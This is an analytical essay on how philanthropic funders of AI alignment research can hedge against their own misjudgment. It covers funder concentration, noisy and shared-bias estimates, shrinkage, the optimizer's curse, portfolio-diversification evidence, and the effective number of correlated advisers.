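# Diversifying alignment funding as insurance against funders' own misjudgment

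## Who chooses alignment research, and how they can be wrong

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and keeping them under human control as they grow more capable. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the alignment research done outside AI companies, and they have to choose between research programmes whose value nobody can yet measure. Their estimates contain errors, which may be in the same direction because the field is small and its advisers know one another.

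A funder can insure against its own misjudgment by spreading its money over several programmes, including some it rates lower, or by spreading the decisions over several people. Both have drawbacks, so how much of either is worthwhile depends on how large the errors are and how much different people's errors have in common.

### Agendas

An agenda is a research programme that rests on a particular view of what the alignment problem is and how to solve it. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of the field, sorted the work of 2025 into about 70 of them. Four examples, the first three from the survey's entries on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Orthodox Problems* (2025), show how far apart the underlying views are:

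- In pragmatic interpretability, researchers use light tools to read and steer a model's internal workings, and aim them at concrete safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model.
- In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to misbehave mildly during training so that mild misbehaviour does not spread into general misbehaviour, on the assumption that AI progress is smooth and that alignment is easier than building the relevant capabilities.
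- Corrigibility research looks for systems that let people correct them or switch them off, on the view that an AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist and that the difficulty grows with its abilities.
- Resolution, a new nonprofit, combines mathematical theory with experiments, on the view that the experimental work at AI companies is unlikely to give grounds for confidence before someone trains a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

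These cannot all be good bets. If alignment is a shallow property that ordinary training can instil, years of theory are mostly wasted. If capable systems inherently resist correction, a technique tuned on today's models may fail when it is needed. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a lasting split over how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. One camp wants to improve language models until they can automate safety research, while the other expects that plan to fail or backfire and would rather pause development.

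A funder's position on that one question can determine most of its portfolio. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for example, limits technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. Much of the research that other evaluators favour would not meet this first requirement.

### Who pays and who decides

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding went from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. For a comparison across funders the newest source is Manifund's *AI Safety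 Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a grants platform that is itself one of the smaller funders. Its figures stood as follows on 1 November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
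| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders together | $32M | $93M |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 percent in 2026. Both shares are imprecise because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another, and many entries are guesses. The totals also cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training, so they are only a rough guide to alignment research. Part of the drop comes from including the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biological and cyber defence. By November, the foundation had published no list of the "AI resilience" grants it was finalising in June. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is about 62 percent.

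Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund reports that he is paying $29 million of the roughly $63 million the fund recommended in its 2026 main round, and that Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original backer, is paying the rest.

Governments also fund alignment research on a smaller scale. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of £27 million, and announced the fund's first 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the fund and argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the field needs conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading labs.

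Far more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Few people direct this money. Grantmakers investigate grants and recommend or decide them, usually with a funder's money. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this full-time for AI safety in March 2026, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles. Hazell, who had just left a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving, called this a 20-minute, low-confidence estimate. It may already be out of date, since Manifund counts 43 grants staff on Coefficient Giving's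 AI teams alone, though the two counts may define the job differently.

Part-timers add to the total. Twelve recommenders advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and fifteen evaluators have signed up with Lightcone Commons, a newer fund with a similar procedure. Some people hold more than one post. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences.

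Each of these people has considerable discretion. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Hazell says grantmakers also write calls for proposals, pitch ideas to possible founders and push applicants to change their budgets and plans. An evaluator's opinion of an agenda therefore affects how many proposals for it exist, as well as which get funded.

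The grant to Resolution shows how large a single bet has become. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs, with Coefficient Giving as the only funder at the start. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. The full sum is about two and a half times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended across 115 grants in its main round, and close to the total Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

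Resolution's programme includes some hedging. Resolution calls it a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and a small part of the base will go to outside researchers. But the bets share the premise that confidence in advance is attainable and that theory can help supply it, so most of them fail together if that premise is wrong.

### Noise, bias and shared bias

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two applicants, one working on alignment theory and one on interpretability. On a 100-point scale, the theory agenda deserves 60 and the interpretability agenda 50. Only hindsight could reveal these scores, so the funder asks an evaluator.

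An evaluator might give a theory proposal 48 after a hurried reading and 71 a week later, after a good conversation with the team, even though the agenda hasn't changed. This difference is noise, and averaging in a second and third reading would help because high and low scores tend to cancel out.

Now suppose that the evaluator trained in experimental machine learning and marks all theory down by 15 points. Repeated readings average around 45, below interpretability's 50, so the funder backs the wrong agenda however often it asks. A second evaluator can correct this individual bias if they lean differently. For example, a mathematician who marks theory up by 15 points brings the average back to 60. Among many evaluators, individual biases that point in different directions average out, as noise does.

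The hard case is five evaluators who all came into the field by the same route and all mark theory down by 15. Their average is 45. Twenty more evaluators of the same kind would give 45 again, with less scatter, so the funder would hold a more precise wrong answer and have a roomful of people agreeing with it. This is shared bias. In symbols, each score is a sum:

score = true value + shared bias + individual's bias + noise of the occasion

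Averaging over *n* evaluators divides the variance of the last two terms by *n* if those terms have mean zero and are independent across evaluators. It does not reduce the shared bias.

Bias affects a funder's choice between two agendas only if it differs between them. Evaluators who overrate both by 15 points still rank them correctly, though they may lead the funder to spend too much on alignment overall.

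Outside the example, nobody knows the true values, so nobody can identify a bias from the scores. A view that everyone holds might reflect shared bias or shared knowledge. Either could explain why, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent by 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. The percentages alone don't show whether researchers and funders found that they learn more from experiments on real models than from philosophy, or just drifted in the same direction.

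### Why the errors stay hidden

Alignment funders lack the quick feedback that would let them find their biases by looking at results. Campos and Schiff contrast AI risk with environmental causes, where a funder can measure water quality or carbon emissions. The catastrophes that alignment funders fear are rare or unprecedented, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. If no catastrophe happens, it is hard to tell which grants helped, if any. A grant's effect also depends on what would have happened without it, so a team that pursues the same line of research as ten others may add little even if its papers are excellent.

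Funders fall back on indirect signs of success. Campos and Schiff point out that these signs often depend on views about what raises or lowers the risk. An evaluator who thinks theory is a dead end will see a new theorem as weak evidence of progress, so the interim results confirm the original choice.

The last $52 million of Resolution's funding is conditional on its hiring and computing needs. A funder can check both within a year or two, but neither tests whether theory makes a superintelligence safer. Even the success stories tend to rest on another judgment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) points to Timaeus, a research group that its programme seeded with $143,000 in August 2023 and that later merged into Resolution. But a larger grant three years later is a second estimate of the work's value, and the same shared bias could affect both estimates.

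Funders learn even less from the agendas they turn down. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", and Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals fail or wait in a queue because no one had time to evaluate them. If a refused team finds no other backer, nobody learns what it would have discovered. Concentrated funding makes this worse. Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that in the fields where Coefficient Giving works, often no other funder can replace it as a grantee's main support. Where that is so, one refusal can end the research.

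Peter Favaloro, writing as an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its technical safety funding, but added that its searches for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. This is somewhat reassuring about the effects of understaffing but much less so about bias, because the people searching would have judged projects by the same standards as before.

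### Two forms of insurance

The first form is to spread money across agendas. The funder in the example scores interpretability at 50 and theory at 45, but still gives theory $3 million of the $10 million. This is hedging, which means giving money to agendas one rates lower because one's ratings may be wrong. Each of those dollars buys 5 points less than it could have by the funder's own scores, but 10 points more by the true values. Hedging protects the funder even if every adviser shares the bias against theory, so long as theory is on the list of agendas.

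A funder might spread its money across agendas to insure against its own misjudgment, but even one that fully trusted its ratings would do so if each further dollar to the same agenda achieved less than the one before. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025), a call for technical safety proposals, listed 21 areas, starred the favourites and warned of a high bar for others. Either motive could explain the list. Because one organisation drew it up, an agenda that its staff had overlooked or dismissed would have got no share.

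The second form spreads decisions across evaluators. A funder can give several people their own budgets (regranting), combine their recommendations by a formula, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does in its S-process, or help build separate funders. Lewars argues for building separate funders, because capable people hedge better when they think about a question in different organisations than when they share an office. Lewars runs a fund and an advisory firm for donors, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. An outside evaluator can also bring in an agenda the original funder never considered, which the funder can't do by dividing money among the agendas on its own list.

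In the example, though, passing the decision to five evaluators who all mark theory down by 15 still leaves theory with nothing. Lewars concedes that new foundations may likewise add little diversity if they hire from one pool of like-minded people, but replies that plenty of able people work outside effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which Coefficient Giving and many of its peers grew. Lewars's example is the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. This is a good answer for global health but a less convincing one for alignment, because an evaluator has to follow the technical argument, and many of the people who can do so learned it inside the effective altruism community.

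Spreading decisions among funders also carries a risk that spreading money does not. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can go ahead if just one of them supports it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Lewars takes this risk seriously but argues that a handful of professional funders who compare notes are much less exposed to it than hundreds would be. Comparing notes can help funders catch one another's mistakes, but it can also lead them to make the same one.

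## Models of a single judge: how much hedging noisy estimates justify

We'll leave shared bias aside for now and consider a funder with one evaluator. The evaluator's scores are noisy, and nobody knows which are too high. If the funder cares only about expected good (the good done in each possible outcome, averaged by probability), there is a simple argument that it shouldn't hedge at all.

In *Slate* in 1997, the economist Steven Landsburg argued that people giving to ordinary charities should give only to the one they judge best. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates the argument for donors who want to maximise expected value. Landsburg's example is someone who gives $100 to CARE, which feeds hungry children, and plans to give $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. The first gift implies that the donor judges CARE to be the better cause.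 Child hunger is too large a problem for $100 to reduce noticeably, so that judgment should still hold tomorrow, and the second $100 should go to CARE as well. Landsburg rejects the excuse that the donor doesn't know enough to choose, because the judgment may well be flawed but is still the donor's best on both days.

*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof that a small enough gift does the most good when it all goes to one charity. If the good done depends smoothly on how much each charity receives, the relationship is roughly linear over a small gift. Each charity then does a roughly fixed amount of good per dollar, so the best choice is to give the whole gift to the charity with the highest rate.

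This is a problem for the earlier example of a funder that gave theory $3 million despite its lower score. That hedge looked wise only because theory was in fact the better agenda, which the funder couldn't know. If the funder has reason to think its evaluators underrate theory, it should correct theory's score, and give theory everything if the corrected score is the higher one. If it has no idea which way the scores are wrong, every dollar it moves to theory is an expected loss.

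### Shrinkage

Noise does affect what the funder should expect. A very high score probably owes something to luck, and so does a very low one, so the funder should move each estimate towards the average of its class:

m = prior mean + r × (estimate − prior mean)

Here *m* is the shrunk estimate. The prior mean is the value the funder would expect of an agenda of this kind before anyone evaluated it. The reliability *r* is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences in value:

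r = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

If true values and noise are independent and normally distributed, *m* is exactly the expected true value given the estimate. At r = 1 the funder uses the estimate unchanged, and at r = 0 it ignores the estimate and uses the prior mean.

Suppose the evaluator puts one agenda at 4 and another at 1, in units of good per million dollars, and agendas of this kind average 2. (A 100-point score would work only if it were proportional to good done, so that 60 meant twice as much good as 30.) If r = 0.3, the first estimate shrinks to 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6, and the second rises to 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

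The gap has fallen from 3 to 0.9, but the order is the same. Any r above zero would preserve it, because an equal r multiplies every gap by the same factor. With constant returns, $10 million in the first agenda does 26 units of expected good, and a 70/30 split does 23.3. The split loses 2.7 units, compared with 9 by the raw estimates. Noise therefore makes the loss from hedging much smaller, but funding only the first agenda still does more expected good.

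### Diminishing returns

Landsburg's argument depends on the gift being small compared with the problem. *Philanthropic diversification* notes that someone who gives a very large amount, or gives to a very small charity, can run into diminishing returns, until their favourite charity is no longer the best use of the next dollar. Alignment funding fits this exception because a whole agenda may consist of a few dozen people, and Coefficient Giving alone supplies more than half of the field's money.

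A funder facing diminishing returns should move money until the last dollar in each place does the same amount of good. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes this as a basic rule of Open Philanthropy's global health work, and adds that returns fall especially fast when the money comes from a single source. In Oehlsen's example, a grantmaker chooses between malaria treatment in Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. It starts with malaria, where saving a life costs far less, and turns to cancer only after using up the cheaper opportunities. With enough money it funds both, though malaria gets much more. This reason for funding both does not depend on any doubt about the ratings.

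To put doubt and diminishing returns together, suppose that when an agenda has *x* million dollars, its next dollar achieves

value / x^η

where η (eta) measures how fast returns fall. At η = 0 returns are constant. At η = 0.5, doubling an agenda's money cuts what the next dollar achieves by 29 percent, and at η = 1 it cuts it by half. With η = 1 the total good grows with the logarithm of spending, so economists speak of logarithmic returns.

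Nobody knows the true value, but it only multiplies the total, so the expected good depends only on its expected value, which is *m*. The funder should therefore equalise m/x^η across agendas. For two agendas:

m₁ / x₁^η = m₂ / x₂^η, so x₁ / x₂ = (m₁ / m₂)^(1/η)

Each agenda's share of the budget is proportional to m^(1/η). Landsburg's advice is the limiting case as η approaches zero, where the exponent grows without bound and an agenda with even a small lead in *m* gets nearly all the money. With shrunk estimates of 2.6 and 1.7 and η = 0.1, the first agenda gets 99 percent.

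With logarithmic returns (η = 1), the raw estimates of 4 and 1 give a split of 80/20, while the shrunk estimates of 2.6 and 1.7 give about 60/40. With η = 0.5, the funder squares the values before dividing the budget, so shrinking the estimates moves the split from 94/6 to 70/30. In both cases, a funder with perfect estimates would still have given the second agenda something, so noise justifies only the extra share it receives, which is 20 percentage points of the budget at η = 1 and 24 at η = 0.5.

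A funder that ignores the noise in its estimates loses the equivalent of about a tenth of its budget. At η = 1, splitting the money 80/20 when it should be split 60/40 does as much expected good as the right split would do with 90.5 percent of the money. At η = 0.5, the figure is 89 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other reliabilities, along with the cost of ignoring the estimates and splitting the money evenly. Both cost columns assume η = 1.

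| Reliability r | Shrunk estimates | Split at η = 1 | Split at η = 0.5 | Budget wasted by trusting raw estimates | Budget wasted by an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 and 1.0 | 80/20 | 94/6 | 0% | 17.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.4 and 1.3 | 72/28 | 87/13 | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 and 1.5 | 67/33 | 80/20 | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 and 1.7 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 and 1.9 | 54/46 | 57/43 | 16.1% | 0.3% |
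| 0.0 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 20.0% | 0% |

In this example, a funder with reliability below about 0.48 does better by splitting its money evenly than by taking its evaluator's numbers at face value. If the funder knows *r*, shrinking the estimates works better than either.

The prior mean also matters a lot. If agendas of this kind averaged 0.5 instead of 2, with r still at 0.3, the logarithmic split would be 70/30. If they averaged 10, it would be 53/47. A funder that thinks most agendas are nearly worthless should therefore concentrate more on its favourites than one that thinks most are good.

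### What the formula leaves out

The shares refer to all the money an agenda receives, whoever gives it. Suppose other funders have already put $9 million into the first agenda and $1 million into the second. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar achieves 2.6/9, or about 0.29, in the first and 1.7 in the second. A donor with $1 million should give all of it to the second agenda, even though it rates that agenda lower. A funder with $10 million should give about $3.1 million to the first and $6.9 million to the second, which brings the $20 million total to the 60/40 split. So small donors can follow Landsburg and back one agenda each, and the field as a whole can still hedge, provided they take existing funding into account.

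The formula also gives every agenda some money, because the model assumes that the first dollar to an unfunded agenda is enormously valuable. In practice, research teams need salaries, computing power and management before they produce anything, so the first dollars may achieve very little. If two agendas each need $6 million to get going, splitting $10 million evenly between them leaves both unable to start. An agenda that would probably do harm, for example by speeding up dangerous capabilities, has a negative *m* and should get no money.

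The evidence on η for research is thin. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for research fields as a good first approximation. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* also treats the logarithmic curve as a fair fit for research, and lists root curves, which correspond to η below 1, as a common alternative. Open Philanthropy has estimated η at roughly 0.38 for the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. At that value, shrinkage would change the example's split from 97/3 to about 75/25. But returns to an alignment agenda probably fall faster, because it may run out of qualified people quickly, while GiveWell's charities can expand into new districts and countries.

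Some evidence of diminishing returns is weaker than it looks. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health planned to limit how many grants one scientist could hold, and justified the limit with graphs of output against funding. Calling Bullshit's *Rule of 21* points out that the graphs used logarithmic scales on both axes, where a curve can flatten even though each extra dollar buys more than the last.

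*Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* also derives η theoretically. Suppose the opportunities within an agenda follow a power law, so that the amount a funder could spend on projects with cost-effectiveness above *c* is proportional to 1/c^α. A funder that takes the best projects first will have spent that amount when it reaches *c*. The cost-effectiveness of the next project is therefore proportional to spending^(−1/α), so η = 1/α. When α is low, there are a few outstanding projects and many mediocre ones, so returns fall fast. This model implies that if a handful of grants do most of the good, funders should spread their money over more agendas, since they will soon use up the outstanding projects in each. People who believe that premise often conclude instead that funders should concentrate.

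The argument for hedging from diminishing returns assumes that the funder can recognise an agenda's outstanding projects. An evaluator who can't will fund projects in a nearly random order, so the tenth million achieves about as much as the first. Noise in comparing projects within an agenda therefore favours concentration, whereas noise in comparing agendas favours hedging because it pulls their estimates together.

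### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage also corrects a more general mistake. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an evaluator who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the real differences between options grow, though more slowly than they first thought. In the corrected figures (Smith and Winkler 2007), three options spaced 1 apart in true value give an average disappointment of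 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and the evaluator picks the best option 73 percent of the time. With a spacing of 2, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the evaluator picks the best option 92 percent of the time.

The top-scoring option is overestimated more when there are more options. If a funder scored 70 equally good agendas, roughly the number in the Shallow Review, and the errors were independent, the top score would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high.

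Andrew Gelman, a statistician who reached similar results independently in 2007, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the top-scoring option may still be the best bet, even though its estimate is too optimistic. A funder whose estimates are all equally reliable therefore errs mostly in the size of its alignment budget. Its favourite agendas look better than they are, so it spends too much on alignment this year and too little on other causes or saving.

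When reliabilities differ, the curse can also change which agenda should rank first. Suppose an evaluator scores an interpretability agenda 3 and a theory agenda 4, again with a prior mean of 2. The interpretability score has a reliability of 0.6 because the agenda's experiments are published and others can repeat them. The theory score has a reliability of 0.2 because it is based on a few conversations. The interpretability estimate shrinks to 2.6 and the theory estimate to 2.4, so the agenda with the lower score should get slightly more money. A funder that compares raw scores will systematically favour the agendas it understands least among those it likes.

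The correction raises the scores of agendas the evaluator dislikes. If theory had scored 1, it would have risen to 1.8, because a low score from someone who doesn't understand an agenda well is weak evidence against it. An interpretability agenda that scored 1.5 would have risen only to 1.7, because the evaluator has better grounds for thinking it poor.

Smith and Winkler, like Gelman's group, estimate the prior from the whole set of options. A funder could do the same, using the average score of all the agendas it has looked at as its prior mean. Measuring *r* is harder because the funder sees only estimates, which mix real differences with noise. It can ask two people to score the same agendas separately. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores is the reliability of one person's score. A shared bias towards particular agendas would also raise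 that correlation, making the scores look more reliable than they are.

### When the prior is a matter of taste

So far both agendas have had the same prior mean. A funder might reasonably give an unfamiliar agenda a lower one, since most new research ideas fail. The funder would also trust its own score for that agenda less, which gives the lower prior mean more weight in the final estimate.

Suppose a funder has backed interpretability for years, and gives it a prior mean of 3 and a reliability of 0.5. It gives an unfamiliar mathematical agenda a prior mean of 1 and a reliability of 0.2. The evaluator then studies both and scores each at 4. The posterior means are 3.5 for interpretability and 1.6 for the mathematical agenda. Despite the equal scores, interpretability gets 69% of the money with logarithmic returns and 83% with η = 0.5. The mathematical agenda would have needed a score of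 13.5 to match interpretability's posterior mean.

This reasoning is correct if the priors are. But a funder's prior about how good interpretability work usually is comes largely from its own judgments of past interpretability grants. If those judgments were too generous, the prior repeats the error, and the formula makes it look statistically justified. An agenda that gets little money also hires fewer people and produces fewer results, so the funder's scores for it are still unreliable in the next round.

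One safeguard is to give every agenda the same prior mean unless there is outside evidence for a difference. With a common prior of 2 and the same reliabilities, the two agendas have estimated values of 3 and 2.4, which gives a logarithmic split of 56/44. That may be too generous to the new agenda, which may not be as good on average as one that has survived years of criticism. The funder can at least run the calculation with both sets of priors to see how much of its allocation depends on the scores and how much on the priors.

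### Equal weighting in financial portfolios

Investors face a similar problem, but they can look up what happened. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio with an equal split, which puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets and needs no estimates. Across seven datasets of monthly returns, none of the models consistently beat the equal split on return for the risk taken, on the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or on the amount of trading required.

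The working-paper version, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), shows how much damage estimation error did. It measures return for risk with the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe asset divided by the volatility of that excess return. For a set of American industry sectors, a standard optimising model would have reached a monthly ratio of 0.38 if it had known the data in advance. Using only past data, it reached 0.08, while equal weighting reached 0.19. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of data. The researchers calculated that, for typical American stocks, the model would need about 3,000 months to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 with 50.

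One of their examples shows how a small error in one estimate causes the failure. Two assets each have a true average return of 8 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, and their correlation is 0.99, so the right split is 50/50. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the model allocates 635 percent of the money to it, financed by a 535 percent short position in the other.

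Later work supports a weaker version of the result. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023. They again found no model that beat equal weighting in every test, though more models now beat it in some. In one set of 24 American portfolios, the standard model that had done terribly in the original tests reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal weights. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the original failure on predicting returns from short samples, and found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting when given more sensible inputs. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

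The financial result is about investors who dislike risk, and much of what they gain from equal weighting is lower risk. A donor who is indifferent to risk gains nothing from that, so the result doesn't show that alignment funders should divide their money equally, even though they have no return data at all. The tests also didn't cover Landsburg's advice to back the single best estimate. Some of the 14 models weigh return against risk, and the minimum-variance ones ignore expected returns altogether.

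With constant returns, Landsburg's advice beats equal weighting whenever the estimates contain any information. With ten agendas and a reliability of only 0.3, the top-scoring agenda will look about 2.8 standard deviations better than average (in units of the true spread between agendas), but its true advantage will average 0.84. That is far less than estimated, but still a clear gain over an equal split, which by definition achieves the average.

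Acting on raw estimates is also dangerous for funders when returns diminish, because diminishing returns penalise putting too much in one place, much as risk aversion does for an investor. In the two-agenda example, at a reliability of 0.3, the even split wasted 2.2 percent of the budget and the raw estimates wasted 9.5 percent, the same ranking that DeMiguel and colleagues found. Funders can't make the most extreme financial bets, such as putting 635 percent of their money into one agenda, because they can't sell an agenda short. But a ban on short selling improved the standard model only modestly in the 2006 tests, and left it with a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in four of the six datasets reported.

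The financial debate is about *r*, the reliability of the estimates. Ten years of past returns predict very little about an asset's future return, so *r* is close to zero, and at r = 0 the shrinkage formula recommends an equal split. Investors who can forecast a little have a higher *r* and should depart from an equal split. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* finds that a mixture of equal weights and an estimated portfolio can beat equal weights alone when there are few assets. Alignment funders' estimates are probably partly reliable too, since evaluators can read papers and question researchers. Studies of peer review give a rough idea of how reliable such judgments are.

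Another problem with equal weighting in research is that each area's share depends on how someone divides the field into agendas. The Shallow Review lists roughly 70, so each would get about 1.4 percent. If its editors had split interpretability into ten entries instead of five, its share would nearly double, even though no one had learned anything new about it. Shrinking estimates towards a common prior has the same weakness, but less so when the estimates are more reliable.

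### Funding a second agenda to learn about it

These calculations all assume that funders spend their budget once. In practice, funders give money every year and can learn from one year's grants before making the next year's. That learning can justify funding a lower-rated agenda even with constant returns, where hedging would otherwise do worse than funding only the top-rated agenda.

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend in each of two rounds. Agenda A does 2.6 units of good per million. Agenda B has a 20 percent chance of doing 4.5 units per million and an 80 percent chance of doing 1, so its expected value is 1.7. Without further information, the funder gives everything to A in both rounds, for an expected total of 52 units of good.

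Now suppose the funder spends $1 million of the first round on B, and that this is enough to reveal which possibility is true. This pilot lowers the first round's expected benefit by 0.9 units, the difference between 2.6 and 1.7. There is an 80% chance that it confirms A is better, and the second round goes ahead as planned. If it instead shows that the funder was wrong about B, the funder moves the whole second round to B and gains 1.9 units per million, or 19 units in total. The expected gain from the second round is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 units, so the pilot's net expected benefit is 2.9 units.

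This argument supports a small grant, because once the funder has learned what B is worth, every further first-round dollar to B is an expected loss. A pilot that needed more than about $4.2 million to give an answer wouldn't be worth running. The gain also grows with the later budget, and would be 11.4 units if the second round were $30 million. This matters for alignment, where budgets are growing fast. But the funder may never get to use the answer, perhaps because powerful AI arrives first or because B's researchers have left by then. With two equal rounds, the $1 million pilot breaks even if there is a 24 percent chance that the second round happens and still matters.

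The harder condition is that the pilot must be able to change the funder's decision. Suppose an evaluator judging the results sees success 80 percent of the time when B is good and 10 percent of the time when B is poor. A favourable verdict then raises the chance that B is good from 20 to 67 percent, and B's expected value to 3.3. The funder switches to B, and the pilot is still worth running, with a net gain of about 0.9 units.

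If the evaluator recognises only 60 percent of successes and mistakes 20 percent of failures for successes, a favourable verdict raises B's expected value to 2.5, still below A's 2.6. The funder therefore stays with A whatever the verdict, and the $1 million has bought no useful information. An evaluator convinced that theory is a dead end puts the funder in this position. To learn from a pilot of theory research, the funder would have to agree in advance on a result that would persuade it, and probably ask someone else to judge whether the researchers had achieved it.

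## Models of many judges: what shared bias does to advice

A funder that doubts its evaluator can ask more people. How much this helps depends on how much their errors have in common, and an exact formula gives the benefit for a simple average of their judgments.

Suppose *n* advisers score the same agenda. Each score has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ (rho), so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are *n* variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so

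variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows. If ρ is positive, the variance can't fall below ρσ² however many people the funder asks. If advisers' errors correlate only because of a shared bias, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from that bias, and ρσ² is the variance of the bias itself. (The bias has mean zero here because it flatters some agendas and penalises others, and the funder doesn't know which.)

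The average of *k* fully independent advisers has variance σ²/k. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number of advisers:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this result for equally accurate experts whose errors are jointly normal, with the same correlation between every pair.

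| Advisers asked | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

If ten advisers' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average of their estimates has a variance of 0.55σ², about the same as the average of 1.8 independent advisers. Adding ninety more advisers with the same correlation raises that equivalent number by less than 0.2.

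Now suppose the ten belong to two unconnected networks of five, with errors that correlate at 0.5 within each network and not at all between them. Each network's average has a variance of 0.60σ², and the average of the two has half that, 0.30σ², the same as the average of about 3.3 independent advisers. The average of just two people, one from each network, would have a variance of 0.50σ², which is lower than for ten people from the same network. Real networks are rarely so separate. If errors also correlate at 0.2 between the two networks, the variance of the ten advisers' average rises to 0.40σ².

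### Reliability and the size of the hedge

Correlated errors make a panel less reliable than it looks, so a funder that overlooks them will shrink its estimates too little. If true values also have variance σ², the reliability is 1/1.55, or 0.65, for the ten connected advisers and 0.77 for the two networks. A funder that wrongly assumed the advisers' errors were independent would use 0.91.

In the earlier example, the estimates were 4 and 1 and the prior mean was 2. With logarithmic returns and a reliability of 0.65, the funder should split the money 71/29, but the overconfident funder chooses 78/22. With η = 0.5, the overconfident funder gives the second agenda 7.5 percent of the money when it should give 14.5 percent.

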